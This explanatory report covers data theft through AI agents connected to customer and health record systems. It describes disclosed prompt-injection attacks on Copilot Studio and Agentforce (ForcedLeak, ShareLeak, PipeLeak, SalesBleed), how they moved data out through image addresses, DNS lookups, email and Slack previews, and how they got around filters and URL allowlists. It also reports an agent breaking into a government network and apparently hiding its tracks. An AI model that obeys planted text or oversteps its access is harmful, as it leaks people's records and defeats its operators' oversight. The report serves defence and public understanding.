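# Data exfiltration through AI agents connected to customer relationship and health record systems

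## What can an AI agent do once it is connected to customer or patient records?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools as well as writing text. These tools are functions that do things like search records, update a field or send an email. Companies and hospitals are connecting agents to their customer and patient databases, mostly to save clerical work such as looking up a customer's history or summarising a chart before a visit. The connection also creates new ways for records to leak or change. Security specialists call such a leak exfiltration, which means moving data out of a system to someone who has no right to it.

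Three kinds of evidence help in judging how serious the risk is, and news coverage tends to mix them up. In demonstrations, researchers attack real products, typically using their own accounts. Controlled tests measure how often attacks succeed under set conditions. Incidents are cases in which real people's data leaked. A demonstration proves that an attack can work, but doesn't show whether anyone has ever used it.

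### What the two kinds of system hold

A customer relationship management (CRM) system is a company's database of customers, sales prospects, deals and support cases. Salesforce, the largest vendor, keeps these as linked records: accounts for customer firms, contacts for the people in them, opportunities for deals under negotiation, and cases for support requests. Salesforce's *Headless Doesn't Mean Ungoverned*, a guide for people who design agent connections, points out that a customer service employee's access can also include billing data, financial records and internal notes, and that a payment method may be stored on the same record as the fields an agent needs.

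An electronic health record (EHR) system is the database in which a clinic or hospital keeps patients' charts, orders and results. Becker's Hospital Review describes a chart as including clinical notes, orders, medications, imaging and billing data. By 2024, more than 99% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the US had adopted certified EHR systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's summary of a brief from the federal health technology office. The EHR vendor Epic has 43.7% of the acute-care market and counts more than 325 million patients with records in its software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

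CRM and EHR systems hold overlapping data. EHR systems hold addresses and bills, and some CRM products hold patient data. Salesforce, for example, sells an edition called Health Cloud for patient data and markets Agentforce, its product for building agents, to health care organisations. A hospital's call centre may work in the CRM system while its clinicians work in the EHR system. An agent with access only to a "customer" database can therefore be handling health information.

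### One request, step by step

Salesforce's guide gives the example of a company that lets Claude, Anthropic's model, look up its customers. An employee might ask why a particular customer keeps complaining.

1. The program that runs the agent sends the model the question, together with a list of the available tools and a description of each.
2. The model writes a short structured request that names a tool and says what to search for. It never touches the database itself. The program carries out the request under some login.
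3. The CRM system checks what that login may see and returns the account, contact and case records. The program adds them, as text, to the model's input.
4. The model works from the longer input. It either answers the employee or asks for another tool, perhaps to open an older case, change a field or email the customer. The loop runs until the model writes a final answer.

Two standards handle much of the connection between agents and records. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a common way of connecting models to tools. A small server in front of a system lists the available tools, and any agent that supports the protocol can call them. Salesforce now exposes its whole platform to outside agents this way, under the name Headless 360. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), an older standard for health care, defines a format for data such as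 patients, lab results and medication orders, and a web interface for requesting them. The two standards are easy to combine, since an MCP server can sit in front of a FHIR interface and offer the model a tool such as "fetch this patient's medications".

### What the agent may do, and in whose name

Read permission lets an agent search and view records, and write permission lets it create, change or delete them. Export means getting data out of the organisation, and it is the easiest of the three to grant by accident. A record system may restrict bulk downloads, but an agent that can read records and send email can still export them one at a time. Any route by which an agent's output can leave the organisation is called an outbound channel. Besides email, these channels include links that someone clicks and images that a page loads from an outside server, because the web address of either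 can carry data.

In older software integrations, the interface limited what a program could do. A program that could call only "get order status" could do nothing else. According to Salesforce's guide, this protection disappears with an outside agent, which gets all of its user's access to create, read, update and delete records and decides for itself how to use it. What the agent can do therefore depends heavily on which user's access it has.

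Under one arrangement, which Salesforce prescribes for outside agents, the agent uses an employee's own access. The employee logs in once, and the agent receives an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one application act inside another without a password. Every call runs under that employee's name and permissions, and revoking the token ends the agent's access at once. Salesforce rules out a shared service account (a login that belongs to a program rather than a person) because all calls would then run as one identity and the per-user limits would no longer apply.

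Other setups give the agent its own login. Salesforce's *org create agent-user* documents a command that creates a user for an agent, with its own profile and permission sets. Agentforce agents that serve the public run as such a user, not as the customer in the chat. Microsoft also models agents as users in Business Central, its accounting and operations software. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends separate identities for agents and people, so that logs show which of them took each action.

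Neither a borrowed identity nor a dedicated one is safe by default. An agent that borrows an employee's identity can do no more damage than that employee could, but a physician or a sales manager can usually see far more than any single task requires. A dedicated identity can be much narrower, but if an administrator gives it broad access, everyone who can talk to the agent can reach whatever it can reach, including strangers if the agent is on a public website.

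### Why a record can work as an instruction

Most of the trouble starts when records enter the model's input. A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the text of the retrieved records as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Training makes models useful by making them follow instructions, but it has not made them reliable at telling whose instructions they are following. As a result, a model asked to summarise a page may well carry out an order it finds there, as Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

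Simon Willison, a software developer, named this prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Prompt injection is harder to prevent because programmers largely solved SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately, and a language model receives both through the same input. Developers can tell the model to ignore any orders it finds in the records, which makes it less likely to follow them. This doesn't rule out an attack, because models do not behave identically every time and an attacker can phrase the same order in endless ways.

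Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can inject it directly by typing it into the conversation, for instance as a visitor to a company's support chat, or indirectly by planting it in content that the model reads later. Indirect injection is usually more dangerous for record systems, because the planted text takes effect during someone else's request and with that person's permissions. Willison distinguishes both forms from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its maker's rules. He thinks developers who confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor and leave their own products vulnerable.

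According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through prompt injection only if the agent has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate externally.

A CRM or EHR system meets the first condition, access to private data, by definition. It nearly meets the second, exposure to untrusted content, because it is designed to take in text from outsiders. Sales enquiries arrive through web forms and complaints by email. Patients write messages to their doctors, and other institutions send charts (organisations using Epic exchanged 9 billion records last year, Fierce Healthcare reports). Whether an agent meets the third condition, the ability to send data out, depends on its other tools. Willison recounts in *ForcedLeak* that researchers at Noma Security found all three conditions in Agentforce, where an attacker could submit text through a sales enquiry form.

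When researchers report such a flaw, vendors generally fix it by closing the outbound channel, which suggests that this condition is the easiest to remove. But the fix covers only the vendor's own product. MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources, and a combination can meet all three conditions even when no single tool does. Willison's conditions also cover only theft. An attacker who plants instructions for an agent to change or delete a record does not need an outbound channel.

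### The routes to harm

An agent can do damage by four routes, and planted text is the only one that involves injection. In health care, it is still largely something experts warn about. In *Health care's emerging risk*, Bettelheim (2026) reports experts' warnings that an outsider could take over an agent working under a physician and have it look up sensitive information and move across clinical systems.

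Attackers can also breach the firm that provides the agent, which may hold OAuth tokens for many customers at once. An attacker who steals those tokens can query the customers' records directly, without having to trick a model.

The agent can also disclose data by mistake, without an attacker. In 2024, Otter's meeting assistant joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

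Finally, an agent can go beyond its task. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body cited by Bettelheim, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending in Australia in mid-2026 broke into non-public parts of a government network that held information on the national health programme. The agent also appeared to try to hide its tracks. Neither the Ontario nor the Australian case involved an agent that a hospital had deliberately connected to its EHR system, so they provide little evidence of how often such agents fail.

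### What vendors offer, and how many organisations use it

The large EHR vendors have moved from software that summarises records to software that writes in them. Epic sells three assistants: Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing. Art listens to a visit, drafts a note for the clinician to review and, according to Epic, "queues up orders based on the conversation". Emmie answers patients' questions using their own medical records. TechTarget reported that future versions of Penny are expected to complete coding sessions and submit appeals to insurers independently. Epic's Agent Factory lets a hospital build its own agents without writing code. Early adopters had it in August 2026, and general release is planned for 2027. Oracle Health's agent for nurses combines voice search of the chart with bedside charting, according to Jasmine Pennic (2026), in *Oracle Health Clinical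 AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*.

The number of organisations running such agents is hard to establish. The most cited figures come from a 2026 survey of 250 US health care leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) gives the fullest account of the results. Of those surveyed, 28% said their organisation had agents in production, 44% said it was piloting or testing them, and 21% said it expected to deploy them within a year. The research firm Vanson Bourne ran the survey, but Imprivata, which sells access management software and a product for managing the identities of AI agents, commissioned it.

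Other counts are far lower.

| Source | When | Who answered | Using agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprivata survey | 2026 | 250 US health care leaders | 28% in production |
| Microsoft study | published December 2025 | health system leaders | 3% actively deploying |
| KLAS Research | throughout 2025 | 3,370 people at 1,742 organisations | one organisation |

Of the figures here, only the KLAS one, from Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025*, comes from a source that doesn't sell agents or security for them. The Microsoft figure appears in *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, 2026).

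Some of the gap must be real growth, given what vendors released in 2026, and some comes from differences in method. KLAS counted the respondents who brought up agents (17 did), whereas Imprivata asked about agents from the start. The word "agent" can also cover different things. In the KLAS research, 79% of organisations used software that listens to visits and drafts notes, and a hospital whose version now queues up orders might reasonably call it an agent. Imprivata's respondents also estimated that agents were involved in 33% of clinical workflows, which is hard to reconcile with only 28% of organisations having any in production, unless many respondents counted pilots or used the term loosely. The 28% is probably a generous estimate.

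The best available numbers for CRM systems are Salesforce's sales figures, which are now a year old. Salesforce Ben, a trade site, reported more than 18,500 Agentforce deals by late 2025, over 9,500 of them paid. Earlier that year, about 8% of Salesforce's 150,000 customers had adopted the product. A customer can sign a deal without having a working agent that can access live records.

According to Fred Pennic (2026), in *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI*, 72% of organisations reported that AI tools or agents go into use without formal IT approval "at least occasionally", which could mean a single chatbot in one department. A survey by another vendor, Wolters Kluwer (2026), makes the general pattern more believable. In that survey, 40% of respondents had come across unauthorised AI tools at work and nearly 20% had used them, but both surveys covered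 AI tools of all kinds. Another Imprivata result is more relevant to records. 37% of respondents said their organisation had an ad hoc or unapproved way of giving agents their identities and permissions, so nobody in those organisations may have decided what an agent is allowed to read.

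## How can an outsider make an agent send out customer records?

An outsider with no login to a company's systems can obtain its customer records by sending the company text that an agent will later read. Security researchers demonstrated this on Microsoft's and Salesforce's products in four disclosures between July 2025 and September 2026. Each time, the agent met Willison's three conditions for theft: it had access to private data, read untrusted content and could send data out. The researchers got their text to the agent in nearly the same way throughout, but they had to find new ways to send the data out because the vendors kept closing the old ones.

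Zenity, Noma Security and Capsule Security, which did the research, all sell security for AI agents and so benefit from alarming findings. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of such reports because so many are overhyped, but still calls Zenity's findings "sobering reading". The vendors' reactions are a better guide than the researchers' wording. Microsoft and Salesforce didn't dispute that the attacks worked, though Salesforce disputed who was at fault for one of them.

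### The Copilot Studio replica

The consulting firm McKinsey built a customer service agent with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, and Microsoft presented it on its YouTube channel as a flagship example. The agent read customers' emails, looked up missing details in company databases and forwarded each request to the right employee. Sharbat (2025) recounts in *A Copilot Studio Story 2* that Zenity's researchers thought the design looked unsafe and built a simplified copy to attack. According to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, they connected the copy to a Salesforce sandbox, or test environment, so the attack put no real customer's data at risk.

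Like McKinsey's original, the replica started work whenever an email arrived in its inbox, whoever had sent it. The researchers first emailed the agent and got back the names of its internal files and a list of its tools. They then used this information to write an email that made the agent send them the contents of a file recording which employee looked after which account. The file in the replica had only about ten rows, but Sharbat says one email could carry about 100. Another email made the agent run its Salesforce search tool and mail back dozens of full account records, as many as fitted into one message. The agent sent the data with its own email tool, which would write to any address the attacker chose.

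Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on February 21, 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on March 13 and issued a fix on April 24. It rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity an $8,000 bounty. After the fix, the emails that had worked in February no longer did. Microsoft didn't explain what it had changed, but Zenity's tests suggest the fix was mainly a classifier, a filter meant to detect injected instructions and keep them away from the agent.

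Sharbat doesn't think the fix made Copilot Studio agents safe. An attacker can reword or translate the same order, or hide it in a harmless topic, and the filter has to recognise every version. Sharbat compares the fix to adding one more malware sample to a blocklist. The advice to companies is to list the exact email addresses that may trigger an agent. That would have stopped this attack completely, but it suits an internal agent much better than a customer service inbox, which has to accept email from people the company doesn't know yet.

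Zenity's test on a replica showed that an agent designed this way would hand over its records, but not whether McKinsey's own agent ever did. CX Today repeats Zenity's warning that more than 3,500 public-facing agents remain open to similar injections. How many of those could leak anything of value depends on each agent's tools and permissions, which the count doesn't measure.

### ForcedLeak

Salesforce customers can use Web-to-Lead to put an enquiry form on a public website. Whatever a visitor types goes straight into the CRM system as a lead, the record of a possible customer. The form's description field accepts up to 42,000 characters (ThaiCERT, *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, 2025), which leaves plenty of room for instructions to an agent.

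Noma's researchers planted their text in that field. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process the lead, the agent treated the text as part of its task. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, the text mixed harmless requests with one that made the agent collect email addresses from the CRM system and add them to an image's URL. When the employee's browser displayed the agent's answer, it tried to load the image, and that request sent the email addresses to the researchers' server.

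Salesforce guarded against this with a content security policy, a browser rule that limited the domains from which a page could load images. But one domain on the trusted list had expired, and the researchers bought it for about $5, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak Bug Exposing CRM Data via AI Prompt Injection*. Data sent to them then went to an address that Salesforce's software allowed, and SecurityWeek judged that a real attack would have had a good chance of going unnoticed.

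The demonstration took only email addresses, but Noma warned that CRM data in general was at risk at every organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. Noma rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. The score reflects how easy an attack is and how much damage it could do, not whether anyone has carried one out.

Noma reported ForcedLeak on July 28, 2025 and made it public on September 25. By September 8, Salesforce had taken back the expired domain and begun to enforce a control called Trusted URLs on what its agents write, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. PromptArmor, another AI security company, says the control removes any web address that isn't on the trusted list from an agent's answer before the Salesforce web app displays it.

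Salesforce told the press that its patches stop agents' output from going to untrusted addresses, and that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area". It did not promise that agents would stop following instructions in a lead's text.

### ShareLeak and PipeLeak

Capsule Security published two more flaws on April 15, 2026. One of them, ShareLeak, affected Copilot Studio, the Microsoft product that Zenity had attacked a year before. An attacker typed instructions into an ordinary field, such as the one for comments, on a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists inside a company. The agent treated the submission as part of its own instructions. It searched its connected SharePoint lists, which held customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, and emailed the contents to an outside address. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based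 prompt injection tricks* (2026), Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious but did not stop the data from leaving.

PipeLeak, the Salesforce counterpart, began with the same kind of public lead form as ForcedLeak. When an employee later asked the agent to review the lead, the agent fetched lead records with one of its normal functions and sent them out by email. According to the news site Claw Times, a single form submission could extract many records, and Capsule found no limit on the volume. Trusted URLs did not apply because that feature controls web addresses in the text an agent displays, and PipeLeak sent its data in the body of an email.

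The vendors responded differently to the findings. Capsule reported ShareLeak to Microsoft on November 24, 2025, and Microsoft patched it on its own servers on January 15, 2026, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft also gave the flaw an entry, with a severity of 7.5, in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that security teams use to track what they need to fix. Capsule called it "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in an agent-building platform to receive an entry. The catalogue's official record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dates from January 22.

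Salesforce accepted that the injection worked but described the leak as "configuration-specific". Customers could already require a person to approve the agent's actions, which would have given them a chance to stop the email. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent and that the fault lay in insecure defaults.

Salesforce's point holds for customers who had switched approval on, but it is a weak defence of the product. An optional safeguard protects only the customers who know they need it, and few would guess that a sales form could expose their list of leads. Salesforce seems to have reached a similar view. Claw Times reports that the company later told the news site VentureBeat it had fixed the specific scenario and that human confirmation was now on by default for email actions. Coverage such as Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch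 AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) uses "patch" for both companies' responses, which hides the difference between them. Microsoft changed its service for everyone and catalogued the flaw, while Salesforce first pointed to a setting and then changed the default.

### SalesBleed

On September 24, 2026, Zenity published SalesBleed, a group of flaws in Agentforce. As before, an attacker could plant text through the Web-to-Lead form, and the text took effect only when an employee asked the agent to deal with the lead.

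三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, reports that in Zenity's test setup a component called the General CRM subagent had access to accounts as well as leads, so text from a stranger on a website could expose data about the company's existing business. Zenity's researchers took company names, deal sizes and email addresses in their demonstration, and stressed that they could have asked for anything the agent's query tool could access.

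Getting the data out required bypassing Trusted URLs, the control that Salesforce had enforced after ForcedLeak. Antipov (2026) explains in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the control parsed certain domain endings and sequences of special characters incorrectly. An address that it should have removed therefore stayed in the agent's answer as an image address, and the browser requested it automatically.

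*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes the channel as based on DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. Before a browser can load anything from a domain, it must look up the name, and the lookup ends at a server that the domain's owner can control. Data written into the name leaves with the lookup, so the image never has to load. After the request had gone out, the agent could still display a notice that security policy had blocked the content, giving an employee who saw it good reason to think the defence had worked.

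Zenity found that data could also leave through Slack, a workplace chat service that Agentforce can connect to. When a link appears in a Slack message, Slack fetches the linked page to build a preview. If the link contains customer data and points to an attacker's server, that request sends the data to the attacker without anyone clicking. The researchers also got the agent to post phishing messages in a company's Slack discussions. Agentforce did not require confirmation for these posts or clearly show who had prompted them, so colleagues would have seen a message from a trusted internal tool.

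Zenity reported all this on June 1, 2026. Poireault says Salesforce fully fixed the Trusted URLs bypass on August 18, while 三村 and Antipov say the fix was confirmed on August 19, so Zenity probably checked it the day after Salesforce made it. The Slack problems took longer to fix. Zenity confirmed on August 20 that Slack messages now identified who was behind them, and on September 21 that the rest of the fixes were in place, including a default that makes users confirm risky Slack actions. SalesBleed has no CVE entry.

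### Why each fix left the pattern in place

Set side by side, the fixes and the attacks that followed them look like this.

| Fix | What it stopped | What the next disclosed attack used |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, April 2025: filter for injected text | The wordings it could recognise | ShareLeak: different text, placed in a SharePoint form |
| Salesforce, September 2025: expired domain recovered, Trusted URLs enforced | Links and images pointing to unlisted domains | PipeLeak: email |
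| Salesforce, by spring 2026: confirmation on by default for email actions | Emails that nobody had approved | SalesBleed: disguised image addresses and Slack previews |

None of these repairs was careless. A vendor can intervene when the text comes in, when the model follows the instructions in it, or when the data goes out. Blocking incoming text is unattractive because companies put up sales forms to hear from strangers. Stopping the model from following the instructions would fix the underlying problem, but nobody knows how to do that reliably.

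Salesforce has described its "core defense" as fencing, in which the software wraps record text in tags and instructs the model never to treat anything between them as an instruction. This makes an attack less likely but does not rule it out, because the tags and the warning reach the model through the same input as the attacker's words. Salesforce also describes a check on every retrieval, so that the agent gets only the records its user may read. The check is useful, but it does not stop the attacks described here, which need only records the user may already read. The sales employee who asked about the lead, for example, was entitled to see the other leads.

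The remaining defense is to restrict how data leaves, which software can do with a fixed rule, without judging what a sentence means. But the rule has to cover every route out, and companies add routes whenever they connect an agent to another service. Connecting Agentforce to Slack, for example, added a route through Slack's preview mechanism, which Slack's designers had built for a different purpose.

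Most of these ways of getting data out were also publicly known before the attacks on CRM systems. Zenity traces the image trick through a series of products over more than two years. In June 2025 the security company Aim Labs published EchoLeak, in which a crafted email made the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot put private content into an image address. EchoLeak got past the browser's rule by going through a domain that Microsoft trusted. ForcedLeak did the same with a domain that Salesforce trusted, and Aim Labs called it a variant of EchoLeak.

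The leak through Slack previews has a similar history. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) relayed a warning about it from the researcher Johann Rehberger, who noted that an app posting to Slack can turn previews off for its messages. In July 2025 the same leak turned up in a Slack connector that Anthropic had already retired, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025) lists it with a severity of 9.3. Agentforce was vulnerable to it in 2026. The pattern also keeps recurring outside CRM products, most recently in the three attack chains against Microsoft 365 Copilot that Simonovich (2026) published in *ReLeak* in December.

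Each patch means that the next attack takes more skill and time. Nobody can buy the ForcedLeak domain again, and a thief who wants to repeat SalesBleed now has to find a new fault in how Salesforce reads web addresses. But so far, new attacks haven't taken a great deal of either. Zenity reported a way around Trusted URLs less than nine months after Salesforce began enforcing them, and PipeLeak became public in between.

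Zenity argues that the problem isn't specific to Agentforce. Poireault quotes it as saying that any agent that meets conditions equivalent to Willison's "has the same three ingredients sitting in the same place". Zenity sells a product to address this, but findings on both platforms support its view. Two research teams independently used incoming text to break into Copilot Studio agents, and three used it to get at Salesforce data, counting the sandbox behind Zenity's replica.

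### What "zero-click" means in these cases

Security researchers call an attack zero-click when the victim does not have to open a link or approve anything. In the Copilot Studio replica, an email arrived, the agent ran, and the records went out without any employee taking part. ShareLeak also seems to be zero-click, since Microsoft's assessment, reproduced in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), lists the user interaction required as "none".

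Press accounts of the Agentforce attacks ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed all describe a step in which an employee asks the agent to process the planted lead. Poireault writes that SalesBleed worked "without any interaction from the victim", but later mentions that the agent had to process the record in the course of normal business. Such imprecise descriptions predate SalesBleed. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a 2025 demonstration in which Zenity planted records in a CRM system that used Einstein, another of Salesforce's AI products. Those records also did nothing until a sales representative asked a routine question about recent cases.

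The label is still defensible under a strict reading of the definition, because the employee opens no link and approves nothing. The employee also makes no mistake that training could correct, since the company bought the agent so that staff could ask it about new leads.

An attacker who plants text in a lead can't control when, or whether, an employee will ask the agent about it. The employee's access rights may also limit what the agent can fetch, so the same lead could yield a handful of records or a large part of the database. But the lead stays in the system, and Antipov observes that every new request that touches it gives the planted text another chance to work.

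The waiting period also helps defenders. After ForcedLeak, Hackread relayed advice to audit all existing leads for unusual submissions. Such an audit is possible because the text sits in a database before it does any harm, which isn't the case when an agent acts on each email as it arrives. The waiting period also depends on how the company configures the agent. If the agent handles every new lead automatically, no employee has to act, and the attack is "zero-click" in the strong sense.

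An attack that depends on an employee's request can get a higher severity score than one that needs no employee action. The company that discovered ForcedLeak, which needed such a request, scored it 9.4, while the company whose product was affected by ShareLeak, which didn't, scored that attack 7.5.

### Whether criminals used any of these flaws

There is no public sign that attackers have exploited the ShareLeak or PipeLeak flaws, though one source appears to contradict this. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI and sorts it into hazards, which could cause harm, and incidents, which have caused it. The OECD files its entry on the two flaws, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, as an incident on the ground that they "were exploited in practice (not just theoretical)".

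The page labels that explanation as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view. It doesn't match what Capsule reported. In CSO Online's account, which draws on disclosures Capsule shared before publication, only Capsule's researchers extracted data, in a demonstration. The OECD entry also describes data leaving "despite patches and safety mechanisms", but according to CSO Online, the safety mechanisms failed in the researchers' test and Microsoft patched the flaw afterwards. Most likely, the AI system misclassified a successful test as a theft.

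Microsoft's assessment lists ShareLeak as "Not Exploited". CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also put exploitation at "none", according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026). CISA considered the attack easy to automate, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why nobody reported a case.

The evidence for the other flaws is thinner, but none of it shows that real customers' data was stolen. The replica held no real customers' data. Noma's report on ForcedLeak describes a chain that "could enable" outside attackers to take CRM data, and reports no victims. Salesforce Ben listed the kinds of organisations that "might have been affected", meaning those with the vulnerable combination of features. 三村 found no real-world exploitation of SalesBleed in the public material.

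Headlines can make security research look like crime. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) introduces the ReLeak findings as a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", but the "hackers" were researchers at Cato Networks, the security company that published the findings.

The lack of known victims is still weaker evidence here than it would be for an ordinary break-in. An intruder who steals a password leaves an unfamiliar login behind. In these attacks, the agent works under a legitimate identity and runs searches it is allowed to run, just after an employee has asked it for something. With ForcedLeak, the data would have gone to a trusted domain, and with SalesBleed, the employee might have seen a message saying that the system had blocked the content. A company that didn't know what to look for could have lost records this way without finding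 out. "Not Exploited" therefore means only that Microsoft knew of no case.

Criminals may also have had little need for such methods, because a thief who gets in through a software supplier's connection doesn't have to plant a lead and wait for someone to ask about it. Antipov recalls that in late 2025 a compromise of integrations run by one such supplier, Gainsight, endangered the data of many Salesforce customers at once.

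## What happens when the company that supplies the agent is breached?

A thief who breaks into an agent's supplier can copy records from many of its customers at once, because the supplier holds keys to their systems. This kind of theft has hit real companies, whereas planted-text attacks on CRM systems are publicly known only from researchers' demonstrations. In August 2025 someone used keys stolen from the maker of a chatbot called Drift to export data from customers' Salesforce systems, and in June 2026 a group did much the same through Klue, a market intelligence firm. The thieves didn't have to deceive a model in either case, so AI may have had little to do with the thefts.

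### How a supplier comes to hold the keys

An agent from an outside supplier usually runs on the supplier's servers and needs access to each customer's records. When a customer connects it to Salesforce, an administrator logs in and approves a set of permissions, and Salesforce issues the supplier OAuth tokens. An access token gives access to the data for a limited time. A refresh token lets the supplier's software obtain new access tokens without anyone logging in again, so that a website chatbot, for example, can save a sales lead overnight. The supplier therefore holds credentials that give it continuing access to every customer's records.

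These tokens generally work for whoever presents them. A thief can send queries straight to the CRM system, which returns any data allowed by the permissions the administrator approved. The queries bypass the agent's model, so a filter on what the model reads or writes can't stop them.

According to Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026), organisations often connect an application for temporary use and rarely remove it afterwards, so it keeps its permissions.

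### Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn conversations with visitors into Salesforce leads. Its owner, the Atlanta software company Salesloft, has more than 5,000 customers across its products, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

The break-in began months before the theft. Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, and published its findings in the Salesloft *Trust Center*. Mandiant found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where companies store program code, from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded code and added a guest user, then later got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder reached the GitHub account or why the tokens were in that cloud environment. According to Mandiant's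 final summary, the intruder also copied secrets that the software used to run, which may explain how the intruder got from GitHub to the Amazon cloud.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's advisory on the theft. From August 8 until at least August 18, the thief queried customers' accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and exported large volumes of data. The thief then searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google's analysts think the main aim was to collect such credentials.

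Support cases can be more valuable to attackers than they seem, because people asking for technical help may include a password or a description of their systems. Some victims reported losing this kind of information, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. A Google Cloud spokesperson confirmed to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the stolen data included victims' secrets (*At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm*, 2025). Mandiant had not yet seen anyone use them in late August, but the theft had ended less than a week earlier.

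The usual figure for the number of victims, "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", comes from an interview with Google analyst Austin Larsen in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. It may include organisations that lost no data. Salesforce said a "small number of customers" were affected, which is hard to call false, since 700 is under half a percent of its roughly 150,000 customers, but gives little idea of the scale. Larsen's colleague Tyler McLellan said that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

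Salesloft told customers on August 20 that it had detected a security issue that day, while Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) credits Salesforce's own security teams with spotting unusual activity. The two companies revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens the same day, twelve days after the first known export, and Google said the attacks stopped then. The attacker had deleted the query jobs to hide the theft, but the logs survived, so customers could still check what data had been taken.

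In its first notice, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, according to Krebs on Security, gave no sign that anyone had stolen the tokens. Salesloft also indicated at first that customers who didn't link Drift to Salesforce were safe. But on August 28 Google reported that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and told every Drift customer to treat all keys stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

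Salesforce disconnected Drift the same day, and then Salesloft's other products. It reconnected the other products on September 7, but not Drift. Salesloft took the Drift chatbot offline from September 5 to 16. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with keys they managed themselves, and Salesloft could not cancel those keys.

### Klue

Klue sells an AI platform for tracking competitors and has about 500 customers, according to Martin's *Another OAuth Hack*. Its Battlecards application gives sales staff short reference sheets on rival products and connects to the customer's CRM system.

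According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), an intruder used a stolen GitHub access token on June 11, 2026, to add code to the service that handled Klue's connections to other products. The code collected customers' OAuth tokens. CrowdStrike, the security firm Klue hired, could not establish how the intruder had obtained the GitHub token. Millward (2026) reports in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* that Huntress, a security company among the victims, traced the entry to a credential that Klue had created for a prototype, abandoned and never switched off.

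Salesforce alerted Klue on June 12, and Klue shut down the affected service that morning. This was a much faster response than in the Drift case, but the thieves had already copied CRM data in bulk from several customers. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) dates the first suspicious activity to early afternoon, UTC, on June 11, so the thieves had about a day at most. Klue issued a general alert on June 13 without saying which customers the breach had affected, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*. Three days later the thieves, who call themselves Icarus, began emailing victims, giving them 48 hours to make contact.

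More than a dozen organisations confirmed that the breach had affected them, according to the *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. Many were security companies, including Huntress, Recorded Future, Tanium, BeyondTrust and the password manager LastPass. Even a security company's own defences do little to protect a key stored on a supplier's server.

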